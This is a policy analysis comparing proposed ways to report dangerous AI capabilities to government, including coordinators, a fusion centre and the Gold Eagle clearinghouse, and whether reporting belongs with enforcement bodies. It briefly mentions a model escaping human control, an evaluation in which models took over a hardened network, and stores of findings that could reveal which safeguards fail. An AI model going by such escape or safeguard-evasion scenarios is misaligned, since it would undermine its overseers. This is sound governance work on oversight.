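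A second scenario in the proposal comes closer to this problem. Academics test an unreleased tool for designing viruses and find that its designs have become dangerous. They tell the developer, and if it fails to pass on the finding, they can use the whistleblower channel. A law could protect them from being sued for using the channel, but it would be much harder to make the developer invite them back.

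Everyone in the cyber scenario cooperates voluntarily. Suppose instead that the company disputes CISA's result and releases the model. Neither the coordinator nor CISA could stop the release, so the National Security Council would probably turn to the Commerce Department, which might issue an order much like the one against Fable 5. The clearinghouse would still have improved the decision by giving officials a written report and an independent check of it, both of which seem to have been missing or hidden in June 2026.

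### Five other schemes

The simplest alternative is to report straight to the export-control bureau. Kraprayoon and colleagues recommended putting the coordinator there because the bureau already received test results, knew about AI and chips, and had contacts at the companies that supply computing power. They also considered the institute that is now CAISI, and noted that companies might worry less about it because its parent agency is not a regulator. They did not count the bureau's enforcement powers as a disadvantage. They expected that a report might lead to targeted export controls, but they were probably thinking of foreign buyers, not a worldwide shutdown of an American product. After Fable 5, a developer would find it hard to see the bureau as only a place to send reports.

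Kolt and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, presented at the 2024 AIES conference on AI and ethics. Developers would report safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society, so that other developers could manage similar risks and officials could write better rules. O'Brien and colleagues based their list of what a report should contain partly on this work. The scheme would spread warnings widely, but every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and some recipients would be the developer's competitors. It also relies on developers to report, so an evaluator whose client ignores a finding would need another route.

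Evaluators could instead report in confidence to a government institute, which would publish a summary. AISI and CAISI already do something similar with their own results. Enforcement bodies could treat the summary as a lead. This protects test questions and witnesses quite well, but it does not hide the developer for long if only two or three companies have a model that could do what the summary describes. The institute would also have to decide what to do when a regulator asked for the full report.

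Independent researchers who test models without permission have a different problem, since the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard reports of flaws in AI systems, company programmes that promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and a way to send each report to every affected developer. Under these proposals, the company learns the researcher's name and usually receives the full details. Enforcement bodies hear about the flaw only if somebody tells them or publishes it.

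In software, a researcher can put pressure on a slow company by setting a date for publication. This works less well for dangerous capabilities. A company can fix a bug before the deadline, but it may be unable to remove a model's knowledge of virology, and it knows that a responsible researcher would not publish instructions for getting at that knowledge.

### An AI threat fusion centre

The newest proposal is an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where government and AI companies would share classified information. Rebecca Hersman, who once directed the Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction, describes it in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). She published the paper on 15 July, two weeks after the Commerce Department withdrew the Fable 5 order. She calls the government's handling of that dispute a "pickup game" in which both sides made up rules as they went.

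In the other schemes information mostly flows towards the government, but Hersman's centre would also tell companies what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. Companies would contribute findings about models' capabilities, risky prompts and answers, and signs of suspicious use, but not trade secrets or logs that identify users. She wants the centre to begin with biology, because there are already many channels for sharing information about cyber threats and almost none for biological ones.

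Intelligence agencies would protect their sources with "tear lines", below which they write a less secret version of a report that can be shared more widely. Some company employees would get security clearances, but these normally go only to US citizens, so many AI researchers would never see the full reports. An evaluator might have to leave its foreign virology expert out of the discussion.

Hersman also identifies a risk that applies to every scheme in this section. Export-control law can treat a finding about weapons as controlled information, so a company that sends it to the wrong recipient may face a fine or prosecution. This makes it safer for companies not to report what they find. She suggests that Congress may need to create exceptions for reports to the centre.

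"Clear firewalls" would stop officials from using the shared data for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". The word "punitive" leaves a large loophole, because the Commerce Department could argue that the order against Fable 5 was meant to prevent harm rather than to punish Anthropic, even though it severely affected the company. A firewall limited to fines and prosecutions would not have blocked that order, but one that covered every restriction might stop officials from acting on a warning about a biological weapon. Any law would therefore have to list the emergencies in which officials could act on shared data.

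The centre's governing body would include companies as well as government. This could reassure companies that they will get something in return for their reports. But an evaluator might hesitate to send a finding about OpenAI to a centre that OpenAI helps to run.

| Scheme | Who learns the source? | What is removed? | Does an enforcement body receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues' coordinator | The coordinator, and sometimes the lead agency | Trade secrets, then testers' personal details | Often, through the working groups |
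| Export-control bureau | The bureau | Trade secrets | Yes, immediately |
| Kolt and colleagues' reporting by developers | Nobody new, since the developer reports itself | Depends on the recipient | If the government shares it |
| Institute with public summaries | The institute | Test questions, names and dangerous details | The summary only |
| Flaw disclosure to companies | The developer | Little in the report to the company; dangerous details before publication | Not unless someone sends or publishes it |
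| Hersman's fusion centre | Cleared staff from government and perhaps from companies | User identities, trade secrets and intelligence sources | Not for punishment |

### Gold Eagle

The United States now has a federal clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, but it handles flaws in ordinary software rather than findings about AI models. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced on 14 July that it was working. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

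Gold Eagle is supposed to stop its members from scanning the same software twice, check the flaws they report, decide which are most urgent and speed up the fixes. Companies join voluntarily. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs rather than ordering anyone to make them.

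Reports come in through VINCE, a website run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says that anyone can report anonymously or leave contact details to join the discussion with the software's maker. Since August, Gold Eagle's own software has helped CISA check reports and remove duplicates. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that qualifying reports become cases in VINCE. The flaw and its fix eventually become public.

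Anonymous reports work better for software flaws than for dangerous capabilities. A vendor can reproduce a bug without knowing who found it, but an official who reads that an unreleased model can help make a virus will want to know who tested it and how.

Only part of an AI evaluation would fit into Gold Eagle. If AISI's Zero Energy test had revealed an unknown flaw in Windows, AISI could have reported it. But the test's main conclusion, that two models could take over a hardened network without help, does not describe a software flaw. The June order deals with models under a separate process, in which agencies negotiate voluntary access before release, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Gold Eagle therefore handles the repairs at the end of O'Brien and colleagues' scenario but not the warning at the beginning.

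The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gold Eagle's value was still unclear and that the government had said very little about how it would work. Officials had not named the participating companies, although Anthropic had said it would take part. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security wants the government to record how quickly organisations currently fix flaws, so that it can later tell whether Gold Eagle made a difference.

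She is also its most detailed critic. She told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon team has too few analysts for a programme this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that finding flaws was never the bottleneck, and that more reports will not help software makers if they lack the people to write and install fixes. They had fixed only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs on Anthropic's own disclosure dashboard.

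A single store of unfixed flaws is an attractive target because a hacker would need to break into only one organisation rather than many. A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities would have the same problem, since its files would show an attacker which models are worth stealing and perhaps which safeguards fail. O'Brien and colleagues recognised this risk and wanted the coordinator to collect only the information it needs to sort the reports.

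Stamos sees no need for Gold Eagle, because private groups already do similar work and Congress had given the government's part of the job to CISA. The Linux Foundation, the security company Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had started their own programmes within about a month of Gold Eagle's launch. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, is more positive and thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Moussouris also sees value in a service that checks reports and removes duplicates before they reach overworked volunteers, if the government runs it well.

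Companies still do not know exactly how the law protects them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act limits what regulators can do with shared data, but its protections are temporary and may not cover everything a company does through Gold Eagle. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) suggests that contracts or government policies could fill the gaps. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, former federal security official Shane Barney says that companies might withhold information without clearer protection, especially when a flaw has no fix yet.

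The Treasury is an awkward home for a clearinghouse. It has close ties to large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos, but it also contains the office that supervises national banks. A bank that reports a serious flaw in its own systems would be telling the department that houses its regulator, so it would want a firm promise about who may read the report.

### Should the coordinator answer to an enforcement body?

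A coordinator outside enforcement would probably receive more reports from companies, because a company's description of a weakness in its own model can be used as evidence against it. Barney pointed to SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers breached in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sued the company and its security chief, partly on the basis of employees' internal messages about poor security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the agency dropped the rest in 2025, but security staff elsewhere had already seen that candid messages could be used in a lawsuit against a colleague.

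However, a coordinator without powers depends on others to act, and the most important defender is often the developer. O'Brien and colleagues say that if a model escapes human control, its developer may be the best placed to contain it or shut it down. This arrangement works when the developer agrees that there is a danger, but otherwise the coordinator can only collect more reports about the same model.

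Separating the clearinghouse from enforcement could bring in more reports from companies but fewer from employees and evaluators. A company may avoid an office that can fine it, but an employee whose managers have ignored a warning may want an office with that power. An evaluator is unlikely to risk its access to a company's models by reporting to a body that cannot act.

A developer may avoid reporting to a coordinator because it dislikes the coordinator's parent agency. O'Brien and colleagues would address this mainly by making reports compulsory. But a legal duty to report covers only what the developer finds, and a company that fears the consequences can test less or ask easier questions without hiding any result. O'Brien and colleagues seem to accept that compulsion isn't enough, since they also ask for legal protections and a way to verify reports.

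Hersman relies more on what companies would gain from reporting, which is intelligence that helps them design better safeguards. This is a good reason to join, and it doesn't require anyone to forgive a violation. It is less attractive to an evaluator, which has no product to protect, unless the intelligence also helps it write better tests. Her centre would not punish anyone, but she presents it as filling one gap rather than replacing other bodies, so regulators could still investigate with their own evidence.

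The choice depends partly on which reports finders would withhold if an enforcement body were involved. As an invented example, suppose finders have 100 reports a year. Companies would voluntarily fix the problems in 80 of them but resist fixing those in the other 20, which are five times as important.

| Coordinator | Reports received | Problems fixed | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from enforcement | All 100 | The 80 ordinary ones | 80 |
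| Inside enforcement, deters 40% of each kind | 48 ordinary, 12 important | All 60 | 108 |
| Inside enforcement, deters all the important reports and 20 others | 60 ordinary | All 60 | 60 |

An office inside the enforcement body does better than a separate one if the reports it loses are spread evenly across levels of importance, but worse if it loses the most important ones. Companies have the most reason to hide their worst results, which favours separation, but outsiders and employees are most likely to speak up about those same results. No data on AI reports settles the question.

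The existing bodies that O’Brien and colleagues cite as precedents do not settle the question either. FinCEN can fine the banks that report to it, but it still gets millions of reports because the law requires them. The National Response Center takes reports of oil and chemical spills and passes them to agencies that can act. A company that spills oil must report it at once and can still face a civil penalty. But under the Clean Water Act, prosecutors generally cannot use the report in a criminal case against the individual who made it, which gives that person a reason to be honest.

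An AI clearinghouse could make a similar distinction. When a company reports its own model, the coordinator would keep the report from enforcement bodies except in listed emergencies or if the company had lied. When an evaluator or employee reports someone else's model, the coordinator would give the enforcement body a lead without the reporter's name. Such a report would give the developer no claim to protection. If the developer rushed to report first, the enforcement body could still use evidence from other sources.

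These rules would be easier to trust if the coordinator were outside the enforcement body. CAISI has the expertise, but it answers to the same secretary as the export-control bureau. A nonprofit such as the Carnegie Mellon institute would be more independent, and security researchers have trusted its coordination team for decades. O'Brien and colleagues prefer a government office because the work involves classified information and security, and keep the nonprofit as a fallback. CAISI is probably the more practical choice, as long as Congress writes the limits into law. The secretary could drop a department policy as soon as an alarming report arrived.
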